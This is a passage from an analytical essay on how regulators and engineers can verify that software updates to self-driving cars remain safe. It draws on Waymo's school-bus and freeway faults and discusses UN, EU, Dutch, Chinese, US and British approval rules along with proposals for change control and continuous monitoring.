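Here is how this might work for school buses, with invented numbers:

1. Engineers state the claim: the car passes a stopped school bus with its stop arm out in fewer than one encounter in 10,000.
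2. They list the assumptions behind it. The car recognises the stop arm, no other feature overrides the decision to wait, and remote workers answer correctly.
3. They choose an indicator, the number of illegal passings per encounter.
4. They set a threshold and decide what happens when the fleet crosses it. Two passings in a fortnight, for example, could trigger an investigation and keep the cars away from school-bus routes until it ends.
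5. Before each update, they carry out a change-impact analysis, which identifies the claims and assumptions that the update could affect. They then collect new evidence for those.

In this example, the August release would have affected the second assumption in step 2. The January incident would have contradicted the third.

Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week. The table shows how well the threshold would work.

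| Actual rate of passings | Average per fortnight | Chance of reaching the threshold in a fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 26% |
| 1 in 500 | 4 | 91% |

The last row represents two passings a week, roughly what Austin recorded between mid-September and early December. At that rate, the count would probably have crossed the threshold by the end of September, a month before Waymo decided on a fix. The threshold would cause a false alarm about once every 57 fortnights, which seems acceptable.

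The same indicator takes much longer to show that a repair has worked. After 1,500 encounters without a passing, or about ten days, engineers could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 500. To be equally confident that it was below one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 encounters without a passing, which would take 30 weeks. A fix that prevented only three-quarters of the passings would still have a 37% chance of showing none in the first two weeks.

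Engineers can learn faster by also measuring more frequent warning signs. They could count how often the software classifies a waiting car as being in a school bus's way, even if the car doesn't move. They could also send remote workers recorded scenes with known answers and measure how often the workers get the school-bus question wrong. Either measurement could reveal a failed assumption before a car drives past any children, though neither would prove that the cars are safe.

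#### What recent research prototypes add

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, warn that a safety argument written last is built around whatever evidence is available. They propose a process that starts at the earliest design stage and continues after the vehicle is on the road. Its three phases are a baseline, the evolution of that baseline during development, and continuous maintenance. They illustrate the process with a safety argument about what a vehicle does when it leaves its operational design domain. The example shows how to organise the work, but it can't show that the process would catch a fault in a real fleet.

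A single failure rate for the whole fleet can hide a dangerous situation, just as average accuracy can in a test. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) therefore separately record how often a learned component succeeds or fails in each situation. In their simplest example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. Engineers can collect these records in shadow mode, where the component runs in the vehicle but does not control it.

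From *r* successes and *s* failures, CUBICS calculates how much the evidence supports the claim that the component is safe (*b*), how much it counts against it (*d*), and how much uncertainty remains (*u*):

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The 2 is a usual setting when there are two possible outcomes. It keeps the uncertainty high until there is enough evidence. This is what the method would give for 10,000 invented cases in which a car has to stop:

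| Situation | Successes | Failures | Support | Counter-evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No school bus | 9,942 | 5 | 99.93% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| School bus, dry weather | 45 | 5 | 86.5% | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| School bus, rain | 3 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The overall failure rate is only 0.1%, but the car has a serious problem with school buses (second row), and engineers know very little about how it handles them in rain (third row).

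The vehicle can't always determine which situation it is in. If it calculates a 70% chance that it is raining when the component fails, CUBICS adds 0.7 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.3 to the record for dry weather. CUBICS can also combine the records into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known failure rates, then on an object detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They report that the separate records exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hid. They tested one component at a time and left combining several for future work.

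That restriction matters for a fault like Waymo's. The cars slowed or stopped, so they had probably detected the buses, and a record of the detector's performance would not have revealed the fault. To catch it, engineers would have needed to apply the method to the whole car's behaviour and choose school buses as one of the situations.

Keeping a separate record for each situation also requires a lot of data. With no failures in *n* encounters, the formula gives an expected failure rate of 1 in *n* + 2, so each situation needs about 10,000 encounters without a failure to reach a rate of one in 10,000. Adding another condition with two values doubles the number of situations. The method also assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays roughly constant, but a software update can change it suddenly.

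### Failures that nobody counts

An indicator based on incident counts is reliable only if the counts are accurate. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm, but in other places nobody may be checking. Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates, had no documented incidents around its school buses, according to Education Week (2026), and other districts did not respond. The lack of documented incidents in Los Angeles could mean that the cars behaved better there or that nobody recorded what they did.

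Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company should be able to produce a more complete count than any school district. But if it used the car's own software to identify encounters, it would miss any bus the software failed to recognise. Relying on the remote workers' answers could cause the same problem. If Waymo had relied on the "No" from Michigan, it would have recorded the car as correctly passing a bus with no active signals. An independent source, such as the cameras on the buses, would help find such cases.

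Engineers may also choose an indicator too late. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, and how it monitors whether they obey the law around buses. A company that starts counting encounters only after a complaint has no earlier rate for comparison unless it kept enough data to calculate one. Without the number of encounters, it's impossible to tell from Austin's count of 20 incidents whether the cars were failing with one bus in 100 or one in 10,000.

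### Who decides that a repair has worked

Waymo tested its own fix, decided it was ready and reported to the regulator after installing it. Nearly a year passed before NHTSA opened its query into whether the fix was adequate.

Waymo has a reasonable defence. Its chief safety officer said in January 2026 that no incident had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Human drivers set a low standard. Austin's schools reported thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by people, according to School Bus Fleet. Five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January. Taking robotaxis off the road during school hours might have moved some passengers into human-driven cars, with little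 benefit to children.

Comparing Waymo's software with human drivers can't show whether an update fixed the fault. A new release could illegally pass stopped school buses ten times as often as the previous one and still do so less often than human drivers. To judge the update, Waymo needed to compare it with earlier releases and with the legal requirement to stop.

Waymo was quicker to restrict its cars when they began driving into roadworks on freeways. Another of its recall filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the sequence. In April 2026, the company reviewed six cases in which its cars had driven past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving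 again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June. It started to return to freeways nine days later.

In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another apparently tried to get around a police traffic break, in which officers slow or stop traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the ban covered only California, but that Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the US.

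The two faults need different tests. The school-bus fault appeared after one release, so a comparison with the previous version could have revealed it. The first freeway recall covers systems going back to March 2022, which suggests the weakness had been there for years. If the old and new versions both fail at the same closure, comparing them shows no regression, so engineers would need to test many kinds of roadworks, including closures with missing or misplaced cones.

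*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police used hand signals. The second problem resembles the one with school buses, since the cars again moved off when they should have waited, but the two may not have the same cause.

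California's ban will remain until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. In June, Waymo had decided for itself when its cars could start returning to the freeways.

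## The UN and EU approval rules, and how they treat change

In June 2026, no regulator had to approve Waymo's return to the freeways, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need federal permission to change the software. Europe and Japan use type approval, in which an authority must decide that a vehicle type meets the rules before anyone may sell it. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that they contain the same technical requirements but work differently in law. UN Regulation No. 185 creates a type approval that many countries will recognise. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, or GTR 26, sets requirements that each country can write into its own law, whether it uses type approval or self-certification.

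### Legal force and start date

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those members of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the UN working party told AFP to expect January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A country is not bound by the regulation if it objects or says it doesn't intend to apply it from the date it takes effect.

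GTR 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and that a country that finds it can't do so explains why in writing.

Authorities may receive their first applications before they have an agreed interpretation of the rules. The UN forum expects to vote on its guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A new group starts work on amendments in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and must deliver its drafts by January 2029.

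### What a manufacturer has to show

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some very light four-wheeled vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the central standard in the January draft was that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

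The regulation does not turn this into a maximum crash rate. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on these sources of evidence:

- A safety management system, which is the company's organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. Auditors examine it.
- A safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on public roads.
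- Monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the same approach in GTR 26. The approach suits software that keeps changing, because a fixed test can go out of date or become something developers train for. But it gives the manufacturer a lot of influence over the standard. Under a guidance proposal listed by UNECE, each manufacturer would explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would do, allowing for differences between countries.

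That choice can make a large difference. Suppose careful drivers have half the average death rate. A car that is 20% safer than the average driver would fall well short of that standard. The distance a car must drive without a death to support a claim that it meets the standard would double, from RAND's 275 million miles to 550 million. A manufacturer could make its target easier by choosing a less careful driver for comparison, so authorities need to examine that choice as closely as the test results.

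The text also has gaps. According to UNECE, Britain pointed out in October 2026 that Regulation 185 gives no instructions for assessing some of its requirements. In a list of corrections summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain also identified the definition of "critical occurrence" as logically inconsistent. Drafters can fix both problems, but the definition affects which events a manufacturer must report. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

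### One retrained model, step by step

Suppose a carmaker with an approval under Regulation 185 finds that its pedestrian detector often misses road workers, so it adds pictures of them to the training data and retrains the network. The older UN Regulation No. 156 governs how the carmaker sends the retrained network to cars. Since 2021, it has required manufacturers to run a software update management system, which an authority assesses and certifies for up to three years.

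The update would go through these steps:

1. The carmaker gives the new software a version number and records a checksum, a value calculated from the file that reveals any later alteration.
2. It identifies the other systems in the car that interact with the detector.
3. It assesses whether the update affects an approved system, adds or changes a function, or otherwise affects safe operation.
4. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker takes it to the authority.
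5. It checks that the update suits each car's equipment, informs the owner and installs it. If the installation fails, the car must return to the old version or enter a safe state.
6. It monitors how the updated cars drive and reports to the authority under Regulation 185.

UN regulations usually allow three outcomes at step 4:

| Effect of the change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The approval documents change, but harm is unlikely and the vehicle still meets the rules | The authority revises the documents |
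| The authority needs further tests or inspections, or the certificate itself changes | It extends the approval |
| The change is too great for the existing approval | The manufacturer needs a new approval |

The carmaker is the first to judge, at step 3, whether the retrained detector still fits the existing approval. If it concludes that the detector does, it may install the update without a new decision from the authority.

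That judgement is hard to make about a neural network. The approval documents may say that the detector finds pedestrians, and the retrained version still does. But it may now miss 70 people whom the old version found, even if its overall score has improved. UNECE's work programme for the next round of amendments includes "system updates and thresholds", so regulators have not finished deciding how much change should trigger a new review.

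Waymo's August 2025 release shows why the threshold matters. It changed how the cars predicted other people's intentions, which may not have involved any new function, so under rules like these Waymo might reasonably have concluded that the approval was unaffected. Step 2 would have been a better safeguard, because it would have required Waymo to list the features that used those predictions, including the one that moved cars out of a bus's way. But an assessor could confirm that the list existed without noticing that a feature was missing from it.

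#### What the identification number shows

Authorities also use a software identification number to track what they have approved. Under Regulation 156, the number has to change when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. Two versions of a network with different weights can therefore have the same number if the carmaker decided that the update needed neither. After a crash, investigators would need the carmaker's version records to find out which network was driving.

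In-service learning fits this system badly. If a car changed its weights on the road, they would no longer match the checksum from step 1, and the carmaker could not have assessed the change before it took effect. EASA's guidance for aircraft avoids the problem by covering only frozen models. In September 2026, the UN working party adopted amendments to Regulation 156 on software identification and updates, according to UNECE.

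#### What the manufacturer reports afterwards

Crash reports come too late to prevent the first crashes, so the European Commission wants manufacturers to use leading indicators as well. These are measurements, such as near misses, that can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The Commission's October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of some indicators on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

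Following distance is a poor predictor of any single crash, because most drivers who follow too closely don't crash that day. It could still be useful after an update, because if a new release makes every car in a fleet follow more closely, the change will be visible in the average within days. But it would not have helped detect the school-bus fault, since those cars were passing a stationary bus. A manufacturer needs some indicators that apply to every release and others specific to what changed.

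Another Commission paper from the same month, which also contains the proposal on fleet recovery plans, calls for explicit links between monitoring results, the manufacturer's corrections, and whether the authority reviews the approval. Without such links, a manufacturer could accurately report a recurring fault while its approval stayed the same.

### The EU's own regulation

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covered passenger or goods transport within a set area, travel between fixed points, and automated parking. The current version, with later amendments, dates from 24 March 2026.

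The EU and UN rules share many requirements, including safety management, a numbered software version and reporting on vehicles in use, but their safety standards differ. Under the 2022 EU text, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. Manually driven vehicles include those with careless drivers, so the EU standard could be easier to meet than the UN's. In the earlier example, the car that was 20% safer than average would pass the EU test but fail the UN one.

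The 2022 text also suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. A fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to support that figure with 95% confidence from driving alone. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's total up to June 2026. A manufacturer would therefore have to rely mostly on other evidence when it first applied for approval.

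If a system uses continuous learning, the EU regulation requires the manufacturer to document how it processes the data. This should help an assessor trace the source of a change. "Continuous learning" could describe a car that learns as it drives, or a company that keeps retraining its models on fleet data. In either case, the documentation doesn't show that the new model is safe, and the manufacturer still has to identify the software that the approval covers.

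The EU definition of in-service monitoring covers data from other sources as well as the manufacturer's own records. In a case like Austin's, those sources could include school bus cameras.

### Unfinished guidance on AI

Regulation 185 applies to the whole driving system, and UN experts are still working on guidance on the neural networks inside it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft that covers each stage of a model's life, from its specification and training data to monitoring on the road. The draft lists risks at each stage and ways to manage them, many of them from existing standards such as ISO 26262.

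One of the risks is "process drift", in which a company gradually departs from the way it is supposed to work. An auditor might approve a careful release process and return two years later to find that engineers now skip a review to meet deadlines. Canada has proposed adding the related risk that AI safety processes get worse over time, according to UNECE. Canada also wants the document to cover regression and "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one.

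The group asked for more time, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026), and the UN forum has given it until June 2027. Its chairs have offered to help fix structural shortcomings in the draft, according to UNECE. The finished document will list risks and possible responses, so it may not settle how much retraining a manufacturer can do under one approval.

#### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

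In October 2026, Japan proposed that regulators examine whether end-to-end systems need rules of their own. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, such systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to introduce in new places. But engineers can see little of how the systems reach a decision, and may have trouble reproducing a failure or finding its cause.

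Those problems make updates harder to assess. If engineers can't reproduce a failure, they can't easily show that retraining has fixed it. They also can't carry out step 2 of the update process in the usual way, because there is no separate detector whose connections they can list. An update meant to improve lane changes might also affect how the car treats cyclists, since the same weights handle both.

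Japan suggests identifying the issues, then discussing whether they call for specific requirements, and only then amending the rules. This caution is reasonable because a requirement to show a list of detected objects could force developers to add a component that has little influence on how the car drives. But Regulation 185 will probably be in force well before the discussion ends, so approval authorities may have to judge end-to-end systems under the general rules.

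### Tesla's supervised system in the Netherlands

In Europe's best-known recent decision, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave provisional national approval to Tesla's "FSD Supervised" on 10 April 2026. The car can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must supervise it. RDW's head of type approvals stressed that it is driver assistance, not a self-driving car, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). The driver remains legally responsible, so the approval was not an early use of Regulation 185.

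Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, explains that the Netherlands approved Tesla's system under a procedure for new technology that doesn't fit existing rules. Tesla had to show that the system was at least as safe as those rules require. The approval applied in the Netherlands at first, and RDW told the European Commission that it would seek approval for the whole EU.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a mixture of data from Tesla and RDW. Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, reports that RDW's data experts repeated Tesla's statistical analysis. They compared test cars using FSD Supervised on European roads with recent Teslas that didn't have it. RDW also reported 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents.

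Repeating the analysis was useful because it could reveal errors that RDW would have missed by only reading Tesla's conclusions. The distance driven is less impressive, at about 15 million miles. That is a twentieth of what RAND calculated would be needed to support a claim about deaths, and a human supervised throughout. Drivers who know they are testing a system may also watch it more closely than owners who have used it every day for a year.

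#### What the approval means for updates

The Dutch authority RDW approved the European software, which it says is not comparable with the American version. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla can update its American cars without prior approval, whereas European law requires type approval before a system goes on the road. Tesla therefore can't assume that RDW's approval covers an American release. Its American mileage is also weaker evidence about European cars because the software differs, just as miles driven with an old release are weaker evidence about a new one.

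UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance of this kind, has sections on software identification and on extending an approval after a change. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, asked RDW whether the regulation's monitoring and reporting duties apply to Tesla's system. ETSC's *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* also asks how RDW established that the system would be equally safe in other EU countries. Electrek reports that Tesla must tell RDW about safety-critical incidents and report on performance at least once a year. A yearly report would be too infrequent to evaluate software that changes every few weeks, so the incident reports matter more for updates.

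### China, the United States and Britain

China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. It covers self-driving vehicles that may ask a human to take over and those that need no human in their approved conditions. According to UNECE, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions. Detailed tests make it easier to compare an old version with a new one, but developers can tune a network to pass them.

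In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it suspects a safety defect. This approach lets companies make changes quickly, which can fix faults or introduce them. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to accept comments until July 2027, according to UNECE. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring after release. States can impose their own restrictions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, according to KQED.

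Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval in advance with continuing powers over vehicles in use. The government must set safety principles that require self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and it can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, including in response to a bad update. The detailed rules will determine which updates need permission beforehand.

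### Proposals that go further

#### Changing what the vehicle may do

Georgios Bakirtzis and colleagues have proposed dynamic certification, in which a regulator approves specific uses in specific conditions and revises those approvals as evidence arrives. A robotaxi might start on dry city streets in daylight. The regulator could add night driving once tests and experience supported it, and withdraw any approval for freeways if cars began to drive into closed lanes.

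This would give regulators a middle option between leaving a faulty release on the road and banning the whole fleet. After the first school-bus incident, for example, a regulator could have kept Waymo's cars away from school-bus routes until the company had tested a fix. A major retraining could also shorten the list temporarily, and the old permissions would return as the new version passed the relevant tests.

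The car or the company has to be able to recognise the conditions. A ban on driving in fog works only if one of them can reliably tell when there is fog. Evidence from one set of conditions may also be of little use in judging the next, so a regulator that allows no driving in snow until it has evidence from snow will never get that evidence. It would need to allow a limited trial, probably with a safety driver.

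#### Approving changes in advance

American medical-device law offers a way to settle the threshold for updates before they happen. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. For software that uses AI, the agency's guidance divides the plan into three parts, which could work like this for a car:

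| Part of the plan | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain on more pictures from the approved roads and weather, with no new sensors or driving conditions |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Compare old and new versions case by case, reject new failures that could kill someone, then test the complete car |
| Assessment of their impact | Explain how retraining could make other features less safe and which tests would reveal it |

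Under such a plan, the carmaker could add pictures of road workers and release the new detector as soon as it passed. The plan would also need to cover any change to the detector's confidence threshold, since that could make it miss more pedestrians. Adding night driving would require a fresh approval.

The plan's value depends on its tests. Waymo's August release might have passed easily under a plan that measured only prediction accuracy. Developers could also learn too much about the approved test scenes by using them for every release. The comparison with medicine is also limited, because a doctor can often question a program's reading of a scan before acting on it, while a car may have less than a second to brake.

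#### Vehicles that recheck themselves

A car could also check for itself whether the conditions of its approval still hold. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering have developed conditional safety certificates for this purpose. Engineers write the conditions and the permitted behaviour in advance, and the car evaluates them as it operates.

Suppose two lorries in a platoon are travelling five metres apart at 25 metres per second and can brake equally hard. If the leader's braking message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and take effect, the follower travels an extra 2.5 metres before it starts to slow, so it stops in time. At 0.3 seconds, it travels an extra 7.5 metres and hits the leader. The certificate could allow the short gap only while messages arrive within 0.1 seconds, and otherwise require the follower to drop back.

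Something similar could work for a small network that learns in service. The vehicle could keep the network's new weights inactive until a verifier proved that they met a fixed set of requirements. The ACAS Xu networks are small enough for this, but the vehicle would also need closed-loop requirements that it could check in time.

Self-checking, like in-service learning, works better for quantities the vehicle can measure directly, such as message delay or braking, than for pedestrian detection. The vehicle also can't check whether the engineers chose the right conditions. Regulators would still need to approve the checking software and the conditions, and decide who may change them.

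### Approving versions or approving the process

Requiring approval for every version means that someone outside the company examines the software the public will encounter. This is valuable for neural networks because a careful retraining process can still produce an unexpected failure. A company with a release date to meet would also be under less pressure to judge its own update harmless.

The delay can cause harm too. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week when the company was preparing its school-bus fix. Waiting another 60 days for approval would have added about 17 million miles with a known fault, unless the cars had stayed off the affected routes. Slow approvals also encourage companies to combine many changes in one large release, which makes it harder to find which one caused a problem. And an authority that only reads the manufacturer's test results may approve a change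 with a fault that the manufacturer missed.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed moving further towards approving a company's processes. Its "AI Management System" would cover how the company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors the results. One advantage, according to UNECE's summary, is that model updates would not need approval again. The approval authority could then examine the company's methods in depth instead of receiving a new network every few weeks.

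A good process still lets through some bad releases. Suppose one release in 50 is bad. A company that issues a release every six weeks would then put a bad one on the road about once every six years. To show with 95% confidence that its process is at least that reliable, the company would need about 150 releases in a row without a bad one, which would take 17 years. By then the staff, the software and probably the process would have changed. An audit can find an obviously weak process much sooner, but it can't establish a failure rate that low.

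Withdrawing approval from a process is also a drastic step if several vehicle types depend on it. According to UNECE, three industry associations warned in September 2026 that the legal consequences of challenging an update-management certificate were unresolved, including the effect on other certificates for the same system. An authority might hesitate to act on a serious fault if doing so could affect vehicles without the fault.

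Regulation 185 already combines the two approaches by requiring both approval of the vehicle type and an audit of the company behind it. In the strongest version, the authority would approve a change plan in advance but still receive the test results for every release. The company could release routinely retrained software if it passed the tests. It would need a decision from the authority before adding new driving conditions, changing a safety monitor or greatly enlarging its fleet, even if the larger fleet used no new software. It could release an urgent repair sooner if it restricted the use of its cars until the tests were complete.

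The authority should also keep some test scenes that the developer never sees, including several thousand for situations such as stopped school buses. It could test every release on them in simulation within hours, and any new failure would justify a closer look. It would have to replace the scenes from time to time, because a developer learns something about them whenever a release fails.
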